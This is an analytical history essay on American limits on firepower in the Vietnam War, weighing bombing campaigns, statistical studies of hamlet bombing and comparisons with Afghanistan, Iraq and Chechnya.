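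The ammunition ratio is less certain. The American figure is consistent with the bomb totals, since three-fifths of 130,000 tons a month is about 940,000 tons a year, and eight million tons over nine years averages about 890,000. The communist figure is presumably an American estimate. Hanoi published few detailed statistics during or after the war, as the historian Edwin Moïse notes in *The War in Numbers* (2024). Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the Americans would have used thirteen times as much ammunition as their enemy.

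Much of this fire was not aimed at specific enemy troops. Hawkins (2013) found that before 1968 the Army used nearly 40 per cent of its artillery ammunition on unobserved fire, meant to hinder movement and lower morale rather than to cause many casualties. Commanders later cut the share sharply, mainly to save money. Up to the end of 1966, only 3 per cent of Air Force flights in South Vietnam supported troops in combat. Half of all ground battles ended within twenty minutes, before aircraft could arrive.

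Isaacs concludes that the Americans could hardly have won by doing more of what they were already doing. Admiral Sharp could have agreed, because he was asking for different targets, so his complaint has to be judged by where the bombs fell. By Clodfelter's count, four million tons fell on South Vietnam, the country the Americans were defending, about three million on Laos and Cambodia, and one million on the North. Time's figures also put the North's share at about 13 per cent. In the South, Johnson placed few limits on aircraft. Pilots needed the consent of the South Vietnamese province chief, and commanders declared some areas "free fire zones", where they presumed that anyone who moved was an enemy. The total tonnage therefore disproves the idea that the United States fought feebly, but it does not show whether Washington wasted the eighth that fell on the North.

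A million tons is about six times what American aircraft dropped on Japan in the Second World War, but tonnage is a poor guide to damage. The first firebomb raid on Tokyo killed at least 84,000 people in one night, while Rolling Thunder killed an estimated 52,000 civilians in three and a half years.

### How the target list grew

Rolling Thunder began on 2 March 1965 with a raid on an ammunition depot well south of Hanoi, the only raid that week. The bombing then moved slowly north, and until June 1966 it hit mostly roads, railways and bridges. Johnson authorized strikes on oil depots that summer, including those at Hanoi and Haiphong. In the spring of 1967 he added power stations and what little industry the country had, including one steel mill and one cement factory. American aircraft first struck the North's airfields in April 1967, more than two years into the campaign. In August they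 brought down the mile-long Doumer Bridge in Hanoi.

By then the Joint Chiefs and Washington were arguing over 57 of 359 targets. In a passage from *Supreme Command* (2002) quoted by the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eliot Cohen writes that Johnson eventually approved most of what the Joint Chiefs submitted, but that the areas he excluded sharply reduced the effect of the bombing.

Some of the exclusions lasted to the end. Johnson never let the Navy mine Haiphong. He barred the B-52, a heavy bomber that could carry 30 tons, from the North until 1966, and then allowed it only just beyond the border with the South. Targets within 30 miles of central Hanoi, 10 miles of central Haiphong or 30 miles of China needed his personal approval. Pilots often could not attack a missile site until it had acted against them. The bombing halts of 1968 then put the listed targets off limits again.

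Weather and competition between the services, as well as restrictions from Washington, limited the bombing. Monsoon cloud covered the North from September to April, and raids planned against bridges often turned into attacks on whatever traffic pilots could find. Clodfelter cites the weather as a key reason only 1 per cent of flights in 1966 hit the Joint Chiefs' fixed targets, a figure the Stennis subcommittee had used against civilian leaders. The Air Force and Navy also divided the North into seven zones and competed to fly the most missions in them. During a bomb shortage in 1966, some commanders sent aircraft out with partial loads to keep their mission counts up. One Navy pilot attacked a heavily defended bridge with only cannon.

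The campaign still destroyed 65 per cent of the North's oil storage, 59 per cent of its power plants and 55 per cent of its major bridges. The United States lost 921 aircraft. North Vietnam's national product rose in every year of the bombing because China and the Soviet Union more than made up the losses.

### Fourteen trucks a day

Whether more bombing could have starved the war in the South depends on how much the communist forces there needed. An Air Force analysis of 1966 put it at 380 tons a day, of which all but 34 tons came from inside South Vietnam. The soldiers ate local rice, and an average battalion fought on one day in thirty. At their rated load, fourteen two-and-a-half-ton trucks could carry 34 tons. (Clodfelter says seven, which would mean loading each one to double its rating.)

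The North was importing about 5,700 tons a day and could have handled 17,200. In February 1967, Defense Department analysts estimated that unrestrained bombing of its supply facilities, together with mining the harbours, would cut that capacity to 7,200 tons. Even if Johnson had approved everything Sharp wanted, the North could still have imported more than it already did, and over 200 times what the communists needed to send south. The Joint Chiefs had already written in August 1965 that the amount the communists shipped south was "primarily a function of their own choosing".

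The figure of 34 tons is probably too low for the later years. A CIA estimate put the supplies needed from outside the South at 50 to 70 tons a day and rising, as regular North Vietnamese units arrived with heavier weapons. American headquarters in Saigon was also undercounting those units. Moïse shows that it reported 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South at the end of January 1968 and later admitted to 93,501. But 70 tons is 28 truckloads, about 1 per cent of the import capacity that the analysts expected to survive. The trucks also had to get down the Ho Chi Minh Trail under attack, so import capacity was not the only limit. The CIA judged the supply routes adequate, and the Tet Offensive supported that judgment, since Hanoi had stockpiled enough for attacks across South Vietnam after nearly three years of Rolling Thunder.

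This is strong evidence against the second of the four claims, at least for the supply campaign that Sharp and the Stennis subcommittee wanted. Bombing could make each ton harder to deliver to the South, but the enemy needed so few tons that the added difficulty hardly mattered.

### The bombing of 1972

After Tet, North Vietnamese regulars took over most of the fighting from the Viet Cong. On 30 March 1972 they invaded the South on three fronts with tanks, heavy artillery and more than 100,000 men. Most American ground troops had gone home by then. Nixon sent more aircraft carriers and B-52s, mined the North's ports on 9 May and began Linebacker I the next day. In December, after peace talks stalled, he sent the B-52s against Hanoi and Haiphong in Linebacker II.

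| | Rolling Thunder | Linebacker I | Linebacker II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | March 1965 to October 1968, with eight complete pauses by Clodfelter's count | May to October 1972 | 18 to 29 December 1972, with a break at Christmas |
| Choice of targets | Johnson and his advisers, a week or two at a time | Largely commanders in the region | The White House and the Joint Chiefs |
| Main targets | Roads, railways and bridges; later oil, power and industry | The transport network, with the ports mined | Targets around Hanoi and Haiphong |
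| Enemy strategy | Mostly guerrilla war, with little regular combat | A conventional invasion | The invasion had stalled and talks were under way |
| American demand | That Hanoi give up the war in the South | A ceasefire and the return of prisoners, in exchange for American withdrawal | A settlement close to the one drafted in October |
| Result | No settlement | The invasion failed and Hanoi eased its terms | Talks resumed and the terms barely changed |

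The mining finally tested the argument between Sharp and McNamara. *The Easter Offensive and the Second Air War* (2024) recounts that American planners expected Hanoi to need four to six months to shift its supplies from the ports to roads and railways, but the shift took weeks. China extended oil pipelines to the border, the North Vietnamese connected them to their own, and trucks moved by night. McNamara had been right that Hanoi could manage without Haiphong, but the mining did hurt. That May, Hanoi's leaders received a report that stocks were low and that petrol and food would need careful rationing. An army with tanks needs far more fuel than guerrillas do, and the fuel had to travel a long way under constant air attack.

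It is less clear that bombing the North stopped the invasion. The offensive reached its height in mid-May, when Linebacker I had barely begun. At An Loc, north of Saigon, and at Kontum, in the central highlands, B-52s and other aircraft broke up assaults on towns held by South Vietnamese troops. Haun and Jackson (2015), in *Breaker of Armies*, argue that these battlefield attacks did far more than either Linebacker campaign to defeat the invasion and bring about the peace agreement. General Abrams, the American commander in Saigon, had held a similar view and objected when Nixon took B-52s from the battlefield in April to bomb the North.

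Nixon kept some political limits too. Early in 1972, Abrams twice asked to bomb the North Vietnamese forces as they assembled for the attack. The White House refused both times to avoid upsetting its diplomacy with China and the Soviet Union.

Hanoi eased its terms after losing on the ground. The South Vietnamese retook Quang Tri, the only provincial capital to have fallen, on 16 September, and Hanoi's leaders then stopped insisting that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, leave office. Nixon had already made a large concession by offering to withdraw American troops and let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. That October, he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, privately gave South Vietnam perhaps a 25 per cent chance of surviving once the Americans left.

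Kissinger and Hanoi's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, agreed on terms that month. Thieu rejected them. More talks in November and December came close to a settlement but broke down, and Nixon sent B-52s to bomb the North. They flew the same routes at the same heights for three nights, and North Vietnamese missile crews learned to wait for them. By the end of the campaign, the United States had lost fifteen B-52s. According to North Vietnamese figures, the 20,000 tons of bombs killed 1,623 civilians.

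On 28 December Hanoi agreed to resume talks on the basis of the October draft. The agreement signed in January differed little from that draft. John Negroponte, an aide to Kissinger, said that the United States had bombed North Vietnam to "force them to accept our concessions".

### Why 1972 went differently

The political scientist Robert Pape attributes the difference to the enemy's strategy. His book *Bombing to Win* (1996) studied 40 air campaigns from the First World War to 1991, and his *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) restated its argument. A state can try to coerce an enemy by punishment, which means hurting its people and economy until it gives in, or by denial, which means convincing the enemy that its military plan will fail. Pape found that punishment rarely works, and that denial often works but only against a plan that bombing can disrupt.

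To seize territory, an army has to mass its troops, and massed troops are easy to bomb. If they scatter to avoid the bombs, defenders on the ground can beat them piecemeal. Guerrillas can disperse and go on fighting. Pape notes that the bombing of 1972 killed fewer civilians in the North and did less economic damage than Rolling Thunder but achieved more, so he rules out punishment as the explanation. The United States made no serious attempt to kill Hanoi's leaders in either campaign. The difference was that Hanoi had given up guerrilla war for a conventional invasion. Pape calls the 1972 campaigns at least a modest success.

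Clodfelter agrees about the enemy's strategy but gives as much weight to American aims. He distinguishes positive aims, which a state can achieve only by using force, from negative aims, which it can achieve only by limiting force. Johnson's positive aim was an independent, non-communist South Vietnam that would last. His negative aims included keeping China and the Soviet Union out of the war and protecting his domestic programme. Nixon wanted American prisoners back and a decent interval before any collapse, and his diplomacy had made Chinese or Soviet intervention much less likely. He therefore needed bombing to achieve less and had fewer reasons to limit it.

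Too many things changed between 1968 and 1972 for the comparison to isolate one cause. Clodfelter (1987), in *Air Power and Limited War*, lists several other causes, including laser-guided bombs and an invasion that began just before the best flying weather of the year. Washington had also loosened its control over targets, the change Sharp's supporters would emphasize. Pape's explanation fits the facts, but so would a combination of these. His book also has critics among airmen, and an article in War on the Rocks says it spreads a misleading account of what attacks on an enemy's homeland can do.

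The fighting in South Vietnam is a better test, because the political limits there were light throughout. In November 1965, B-52s dropped 344 tons of bombs on two North Vietnamese regiments in the Ia Drang valley and wrecked their counterattack. At Khe Sanh in early 1968, B-52s dropped nearly 60,000 tons, and with other aircraft and artillery they destroyed two divisions. Between these battles, B-52s flew thousands of missions against suspected guerrilla positions, and the Air Force could not say what most of them had achieved. Johnson was president throughout this period and the bombers had no laser-guided weapons, but the results varied with whether the enemy massed its forces, much as Pape would expect.

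The bombing of Laos shows the limits of air power even against a conventional army's supplies. In the dry season before the 1972 invasion, American B-52s and new gunships that could find targets at night attacked the Ho Chi Minh Trail. By North Vietnamese accounts, they destroyed 4,228 trucks, but the invasion went ahead. The bombing's failure to prevent it does not discredit Palmer's plan to block the trail with troops. The South Vietnamese push into Laos in 1971 tried to cut the trail and ended in a disorderly retreat, but it was a raid without American infantry, and the North Vietnamese had prepared for it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how eight divisions would have fared if they had dug in for years.

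### Would an early blow have worked?

Airmen make the serious counterargument that Rolling Thunder never tested what they had proposed. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs drew up plans to hit 94 targets in 16 days, using B-52s among other aircraft, and to mine Haiphong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Bogus Charges Against Airpower* (2002) points out that American aircraft eventually hit most of the 94, but over three years. The delays gave North Vietnam time to prepare, as the officers had complained in 1967. By August of that year it had 200 missile sites, 7,000 anti-aircraft guns and 80 fighters. In the airmen's view, Linebacker II was the first real attempt at strategic bombing of the North, and it brought Hanoi back to negotiations in eleven days. Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 1973 that air power had at last been "given its day in court".

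The airmen are right that going slowly helped North Vietnam's defenses. A defender who knows which targets are safe can put his guns around the others, and pauses give him time to rearrange them. This happened even in Linebacker II, when Hanoi used the Christmas break to move missile batteries and assemble more missiles. Gradualism almost certainly led to the deaths of more American airmen, and it did not persuade Hanoi to settle.

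A fast campaign would not necessarily have won. If Johnson had ordered the early plan when the Joint Chiefs proposed it, in the second half of 1964, it would have run into the winter monsoon. Only the B-52, which could bomb by radar through cloud, could have kept up the pace, so the ban on using it over the North mattered a great deal. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the bomber could have struck many targets much harder from the start. But the targets were of little value, because North Vietnam had fewer than ten power plants and got its weapons from abroad. The war in the South was then mostly a guerrilla war that required little support from the North. The South Vietnamese government changed hands seven times in 1964 alone.

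A 16-day campaign would therefore have had to shock Hanoi's leaders into giving up before they learned how much bombing they could withstand. Rolling Thunder is some evidence against this, since Hanoi eventually lost most of the 94 targets and fought on. The evidence isn't conclusive, because losing a power station every few months is different from losing them all in two weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine concedes that the Joint Chiefs' plans might have failed.

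The December 1972 bombing cannot show whether heavier bombing would have worked in 1965, because Nixon was demanding much less than Johnson had. Nixon wanted Hanoi to sign an agreement that Hanoi itself had drafted, which removed the Americans and left Hanoi's army in the South. Johnson wanted Hanoi to abandon a war it had been fighting for years. A government might well accept Nixon's terms under bombing and still refuse Johnson's. Air & Space Forces Magazine fairly replies that nobody can know whether Hanoi would have signed without the December raids. But Thieu had blocked the October agreement, so part of the problem lay in Saigon, which the raids did not target.

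Nixon said on television in 1988 that his greatest mistake as president was not bombing as hard in 1969 as he did in 1972. He believed that doing so would have ended the war in 1969. Clodfelter (2015) argues that Nixon had not understood how much the war had changed by 1972. After its losses at Tet, Hanoi had gone back to occasional guerrilla attacks, so bombing in 1969 would have faced the same problem as Rolling Thunder.

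The events of 1972 do support Lewis Sorley's separate argument about the end of the war. They show that American aircraft could break a conventional invasion as long as South Vietnamese troops held their ground. The invasion of 1975 was also conventional, but no American aircraft opposed it. Even if they had, the United States would have had to be ready to send them back each time Hanoi rebuilt its army.

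## Statistical studies of firepower and restraint

About half of all American bombs fell on South Vietnam, where Johnson placed few limits on aircraft. That makes it the best place to test whether heavier firepower could beat the Viet Cong. American officers regularly rated the security of thousands of hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village, and pilots reported where they had bombed. Researchers have compared the two sets of records to see whether the Viet Cong grew weaker or stronger in the places that aircraft bombed.

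### Why simple comparisons mislead

Planners sent aircraft where they thought the enemy was. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found that American aircraft bombed hamlets fully under Viet Cong control about ten times as often as hamlets fully under government control. A simple comparison of bombed hamlets with the rest would therefore find many more guerrillas in the bombed ones, but the difference would mostly reflect the planners' choice of targets rather than the effect of the bombing.

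The error can also make bombing look more effective than it was. If commanders bomb a district after an unusually violent month, the next month will probably be quieter whatever they do, and the bombing will appear to be the cause. Comparing whole wars is no more reliable, because governments may turn to heavier force when they are already losing. A convincing study needs to compare places that were alike beforehand but received different amounts of bombing for reasons unrelated to the enemy's strength there.

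### Bombing and control of hamlets in 1969

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas studied more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. American district advisers had filled in detailed questionnaires for the Hamlet Evaluation System, a computerised record of security in the countryside. Their answers yielded a rating of Viet Cong military strength near each hamlet, from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full Viet Cong control). The researchers counted the air raids within two kilometres of each hamlet's centre and found that about a third of the hamlets had at least one in those six months. The ground war was fairly quiet at the time and the government was gaining in the countryside, so the period was a fair test of whether bombing worked.

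One study compared hamlets that aircraft bombed in September with unbombed hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Of the hamlets fully under Viet Cong control in July, 74 per cent of the bombed ones were still in that category in December, against 51 per cent of the others. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, about half of the unbombed ones had improved by December, against 39 per cent of the bombed ones.

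Because hamlets with the same rating could still differ in ways that mattered, Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that resembled them in population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border and earlier control, both in the hamlet and in the district around it. The gap remained, and they estimated that bombing made a hamlet fully controlled by the Viet Cong in July about 13 percentage points more likely to be under full Viet Cong control in December. Matching can only account for recorded differences, however, and the researchers had no data on what ground troops were doing nearby. They think it unlikely that ground operations explain the result, partly because the rules tied most air strikes to troops or observers on the ground.

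Their other method used instruments, which are variables that affect how much bombing a place receives and affect the outcome only through that bombing. They used each hamlet's control ratings in July and August to predict the bombing in September, and held the September rating constant. This again linked bombing to Viet Cong gains, but the size of the estimate is hard to believe. In one version, any bombing at all moved a hamlet 9.2 points towards the Viet Cong, on a scale where the largest possible move is four. The likely cause is that the ratings were imprecise. If so, the July and August ratings held information about who controlled a hamlet that the September rating missed, and the calculation wrongly attributed the effect of that information to the bombing. A standard test of the two instruments found no problem, but it compares them with each other and can miss a flaw they share.

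The matched comparison is therefore the better evidence. It supports the conclusion that bombing near hamlets helped the Viet Cong in late 1969, but not the researchers' stronger claim that more bombing would probably have hastened the communist victory.

### Bombs that followed a rounding error

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, criticised that use of earlier Viet Cong activity as an instrument and found a better one inside the same evaluation system. The system's computer turned answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the local economy into 19 scores from 1 to 5. It then rounded each score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores in stages into a single grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Of these results, planners saw only the grade, which they used along with much other information to choose targets for air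 strikes.

The rounding created something close to an experiment. Suppose, for simplicity, that a hamlet's grade depended on two scores. If the scores were 4.7 and 4.5, the computer rounded both up to 5 and gave the hamlet an A. If they were 4.7 and 4.49, it rounded them to 5 and 4, averaged these, rounded down, and gave the hamlet a B. Life in the two hamlets was practically the same, but planners saw the second as less secure, and it was more likely to be hit.

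Nobody had kept the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and from computer tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They compared hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it. In the following quarter, the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets below the threshold. The average share was 28 per cent. From then until the Americans withdrew, the difference averaged 4.4 points.

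Several checks suggest that the grade alone caused the difference. The hamlets on either side had suffered similar numbers of Viet Cong attacks since 1964. The grade had no immediate effect on where ground troops operated. In 1969, when the computer was already producing grades but nobody sent them to the planners, hamlets below the threshold received no extra bombing.

To estimate the effect of bombing, Dell and Querubin in essence divided the jump in an outcome at the threshold by the jump in bombing:

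effect of bombing = (change in outcome at the threshold) ÷ (change in bombing at the threshold)

The jump in the chance that a Viet Cong guerrilla squad was present is about 4.5 percentage points. Dividing this by the 4.4-point jump in bombing gives a rise of roughly one point in that chance for each point of bombing. The average hamlet came under fire in 26 per cent of months, so average bombing raised the chance by about 27 points compared with no bombing.

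| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of average bombing, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians, per month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
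| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so their growth means that bombing brought in local recruits and did not merely attract Viet Cong units from elsewhere. Nearby villages changed little, and usually in the same direction. Few people moved to the towns because of the bombing, although some American officials had hoped many would. Bombing also led to more bombing, because a bombed hamlet became less secure, received a worse grade the next quarter and was then more likely to be bombed again.

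The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The margin of error for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 points to 49, and the rise in attacks is just short of statistical significance. Dell and Querubin, like Kocher and colleagues, relied mostly on the advisers' questionnaires, so the two studies are not independent confirmation of each other. Wartime critics accused the advisers of exaggerating progress. But general optimism would not produce a difference between neighbouring grades, and opinion surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers showed a similar pattern, with people just below the thresholds reporting more Viet Cong terrorism and thinking less of the police.

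The estimates also reflect only strikes that planners ordered on thin information. Planners with good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters would have bombed it whatever the grade, so such raids do not affect the results. Four-fifths of the observations lay near the two upper thresholds, in places the government held reasonably well, and the grades did not cover hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled outright.

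### Army and Marine areas

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting. The Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the one next to it. Marine units put small teams into villages to work with local militia, and they built schools and ran clinics. The Army relied more on large search-and-destroy operations and heavy fire. According to the military historian Austin Long, when the Army took over some Marine districts in 1967, 88 per cent of the artillery rounds it fired there had no specific target, and people became refugees five times faster than before.

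Near the boundary between the regions, hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and 48 points less likely to suffer a Viet Cong attack. They also had better schooling and health care. But the Viet Cong's political organisation was just as active on both sides, so the Marines seem to have suppressed the armed guerrillas without dismantling the movement behind them.

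The comparison between the Army and Marine regions is weaker evidence than the rounding thresholds because it rests on one boundary and about 300 hamlets, and the two services differed in more than their methods. For instance, Marine officers could spend a year in a combat post, while Army officers usually spent six months. Only 13 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary took part in the opinion surveys, so the finding that people in the Marine region liked Americans more comes from a looser comparison over a much wider area. Still, the results fit Krepinevich's complaint that the Army was too conventional, and they are some evidence against the view that it needed fewer restrictions in the villages.

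### "Courageous restraint" in Afghanistan

Soldiers and commanders had a very similar argument in Afghanistan. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force fighting the Taliban. He had spent years directing raids on terrorist leaders in Iraq, but he concluded that ISAF would lose the Afghan public's support if it kept killing civilians. In July he issued a directive telling commanders to limit air strikes and other heavy fire against houses, even at some added risk to their own troops. The policy became known as "courageous restraint".

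A general imposed the limits on firepower in Afghanistan as his way of winning, whereas the limits at issue in Vietnam came from a president who feared a wider war. Soldiers in Afghanistan nevertheless made similar complaints. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, quote a British non-commissioned officer in Helmand province who said, "Our hands are tied". They also describe a platoon of US Army Rangers that came under fire from a thick-walled compound and had a man seriously wounded. The platoon could not silence the enemy with its own weapons, so it asked for a missile from a supporting helicopter. Its superiors refused and told it to withdraw.

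The directive never removed the right of self-defence, and officers who applied it more strictly than its wording required caused part of the trouble. General David Petraeus, who had written about the Never-Again Club as a younger officer, replaced McChrystal in July 2010. He gave protecting troops the same priority as protecting civilians and forbade subordinate commanders from adding their own limits. He still emphasised avoiding civilian deaths.

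The policy did protect civilians from ISAF, which killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before it and about 0.02 afterwards. The fall began in late May, before the written directive, so the new commander's message may have mattered as much as the rules. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per incident throughout. Felter and Shapiro concede that the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths that year.

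### Civilian casualties and later attacks

McChrystal's case depended on the prediction that killing fewer civilians would lead to fewer attacks. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) tested this with detailed military records from both wars. In Afghanistan, attacks rose over a period of six weeks to six months after ISAF caused civilian casualties. The rise was not immediate, and deaths in one area did not raise violence in others. The researchers took this as a sign that the deaths helped insurgents recruit local people, which takes time, rather than that the news angered the whole country.

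Jacob Shapiro, one of the researchers, said at a Washington talk reported by RFE/RL that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks. In Helmand, he said, avoiding ten such incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

Those figures address only half of the soldiers' complaint, because Felter and Shapiro don't estimate any American casualties that resulted when commanders refused fire support. If the rules that prevented ten incidents in Helmand also caused two such casualties, American troops were worse off in the short run. Their case for the policy therefore has to rest on the wider gain in public support and intelligence, or on the civilians' moral claim to protection. Felter also had a stake in the answer because he had led the ISAF team that helped explain McChrystal's aims to the troops.

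The findings for Iraq are less consistent. In 2010, Condra and colleagues found no reaction there like the one in Afghanistan. In 2017, Felter and Shapiro reported a brief one, with about two extra attacks in an average district in the two weeks after a typical incident. Calls to coalition tip lines also fell by about 1.6 in the following week. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* also finds that Iraqis gave fewer tips after coalition forces killed civilians, and more after insurgents did. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found that Afghans also gave the security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed them. Civilian deaths therefore seem to hurt whichever side causes them, though how much and for how long depends on the war.

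Heavy-handed ground operations may have a similar effect. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) compares raids in and around Baghdad between 2004 and early 2006 with milder measures in similar places. For every two or three raids, insurgents set off about one more roadside bomb within roughly three kilometres and twelve days than they did after the milder measures.

Studies of Iraq face a further difficulty because aircraft struck almost every day and a strike could affect places kilometres away. A researcher who treats the next town as untouched will get the wrong answer. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) describes a newer method, by Papadogeorgou and colleagues, that avoids this error by studying the whole pattern of strikes at once. The method estimates how many attacks would have followed if commanders had spread their strikes differently.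 But it needs an accurate model of how commanders chose their targets, so selection remains a problem.

### Evidence that firepower can work

The best-known contrary result comes from Chechnya, where the political scientist Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with villages it had not. He found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages. Russian gunners were often drunk and fired at random intervals, so Lyall argues that chance largely decided which villages they hit. If he is right, his study deals with selection bias about as well as Dell and Querubin's.

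Kocher and colleagues suggest that Lyall measured the wrong thing. Insurgents who fully control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks can mean that they are winning. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dell and Querubin measured attacks as well as control, and their estimate for attacks is positive. Kocher and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that the insurgents were organised differently. Chechen fighters belonged to small local groups, and frightened neighbours might have persuaded them to stop or leave. Unarmed villagers could do little to make the Viet Cong leave, because it had a national hierarchy and support from Hanoi. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why shelling worked in Chechnya and bombing failed in Vietnam.

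American commanders fighting the Islamic State group made a different case for heavy force. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) recounts that General Stephen Townsend argued in 2017 that the best way to end the suffering in Mosul and Raqqa was to win there quickly. Counting attacks in the few weeks after firepower is used cannot refute this argument, because it concerns the total harm over a whole campaign. Evidence from Afghanistan also gives it some support, since insurgents caused most of the civilian deaths there and limits on ISAF's firepower helped the insurgents survive. But the argument assumes that firepower brings victory sooner, which is more plausible against an enemy defending a city than against part-time guerrillas who live in the villages under attack.

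### From the villages to the whole war

All these studies compare places within a war, or the same place at different times, so they cannot measure the effect of actions that would have affected every hamlet at once, such as closing Haiphong in 1965, blocking the Ho Chi Minh Trail with troops or invading the North. The second of the four claims is that a forbidden option would have broken Hanoi's ability or will to fight. The studies provide evidence on this claim only for the guerrilla war, where they suggest that more bombing near villages would have given the Viet Cong more recruits. They do not contradict the record of Khe Sanh or An Loc, where aircraft hit massed regular troops.

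These studies bear more directly on the fourth claim, that South Vietnam would then have survived. Dell and Querubin found that bombing made the government less able to collect taxes, fill its village committees and keep schools open, and a government that cannot do these things is poorly placed to outlast its ally's departure. But control of the villages was not enough to save South Vietnam. Most hamlets had moved into government control by 1971, as Kocher and colleagues note, and Saigon still fell four years later.

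This evidence slightly supports one version of the critique. General Palmer's line across Laos would have moved the American divisions away from most villages. If their aircraft and artillery had gone with them, the villages would have escaped much of the fire that was helping the Viet Cong recruit. But the South Vietnamese troops left to defend the villages might well have called in the same aircraft.

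## Documents from Washington, Hanoi and Beijing

Officials in Washington, Hanoi and Beijing left records of what they advised, promised and threatened during the war. Some of these records concern options that Johnson never tried. They are most directly relevant to two of the four claims: that the restraints ruled out a decisive option, and that this option would not have brought an intolerable wider war.

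### What the Joint Chiefs advised

The Joint Chiefs objected to gradualism before it began. On 30 May 1964 they met without their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, and wrote a memo to McNamara complaining of "a confusion" about objectives and how to reach them. They also doubted that military force was a good way to send messages. Ricks, a journalist who wrote a history of American generalship, draws on McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) to trace what happened to the memo. Taylor withdrew it from McNamara's office, saying he was not sure it reflected the chiefs' views. The chiefs revised it and sent it to a conference in Honolulu, asking Taylor to deliver it there. He refused and argued against their position.

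Taylor soon left for Saigon as ambassador, and General Earle Wheeler replaced him as chairman. Late in 1964 Wheeler told McNamara that the chiefs were ready to give Johnson a choice between taking the war vigorously to the North and withdrawing American forces from the South. McNamara kept them in line by promising to consider a series of escalations, up to a land war with China, though he wanted none of them. When the chiefs put their views in a memo to the president, McNamara left out a key phrase.

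McMaster blames both sides for this. Johnson, McNamara and Taylor wanted the chiefs' support without their advice, and the chiefs let themselves be shut out. The chiefs were also divided. At a White House meeting in September 1964, Wheeler reported that the heads of the Air Force and the Marines wanted to start heavy air strikes on the North, while he and the heads of the Army and Navy accepted Taylor's advice to wait. A president who preferred to wait could easily use this split. Ricks concludes that the real fault was that senior officers took too little part in the decisions, not that civilians took too much.

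By November 1965 the chiefs agreed. Charles Cooper, then a Marine major who had come along to hold the maps, later recalled that they went to the White House to ask for a fast, overwhelming air campaign, with mines and a blockade to close the North's harbours. He said Johnson left them standing while he listened, then swore at them and accused them of trying to start a third world war. The details rest on Cooper's memory and deserve some caution, but the request matches what the chiefs were recommending on paper, and Johnson's fear of a wider war appears throughout the records of his presidency.

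General Harold Johnson, the Army chief, told students years later that he had once decided to resign and changed his mind on the way to the White House. He called this a "lapse in moral courage". If Johnson remembered correctly, Herbert Schandler, the historian Summers cites, was wrong to think that none of the Joint Chiefs had considered resigning.

### Frank advice or self-protection

In *Masters of War* (1996), the historian Robert Buzzanco found that many senior officers had doubted since the 1950s that the United States could win in Vietnam without excessive losses or spending. They went along with the war once presidents had committed the country to it. Then, in his account, they asked for troops, targets and reserve call-ups that they expected Johnson to refuse, so that civilians would take the blame if the war went badly. One of his main examples is the request for 206,000 more men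 after the Tet Offensive, which Johnson was very unlikely to grant.

The advice of late 1964 to strike hard or withdraw is consistent with both books. McMaster treats it as frank counsel that McNamara weakened before it reached the president. Following Buzzanco's argument, it can also be read as safe advice, since officers who had asked for everything could hardly be blamed if Johnson gave them less and lost. Memoranda seldom reveal such motives, and the same officer may well have wanted both to be candid and to avoid blame.

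Which account is right matters for the critique. If the chiefs had a plan they expected to win the war, Johnson turned down something his professional advisers thought decisive. If many of them doubted that any plan would win it, their later complaint that he had denied them victory is much weaker. On either account the chiefs asked for the air campaign and Johnson refused it, so the restraint was real, but whether it ruled out anything decisive remains an open question.

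### How many men and how many years

The estimates Johnson received suggest that his generals did not expect a quick victory. After visiting South Vietnam in March 1965, General Harold Johnson warned the president that the war might take 500,000 American troops and five years. General Wallace Greene, the Marine commandant, gave the same figures at the White House on 22 July, six days before the president announced the first of his large troop increases. The journalist David Halberstam later reported Wheeler's estimate that driving the last Viet Cong out of the South would take 700,000 to a million men and about seven years. Wheeler thought that just preventing a communist takeover would take fewer men.

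Greene wanted to lift several of the restraints. At the same meeting he proposed bombing the North's oil stores, airfields and industry, and blockading Cambodia, but he still expected the war to last five years. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the belief that Johnson passed up a short war, though Johnson could still have passed up a long and successful one.

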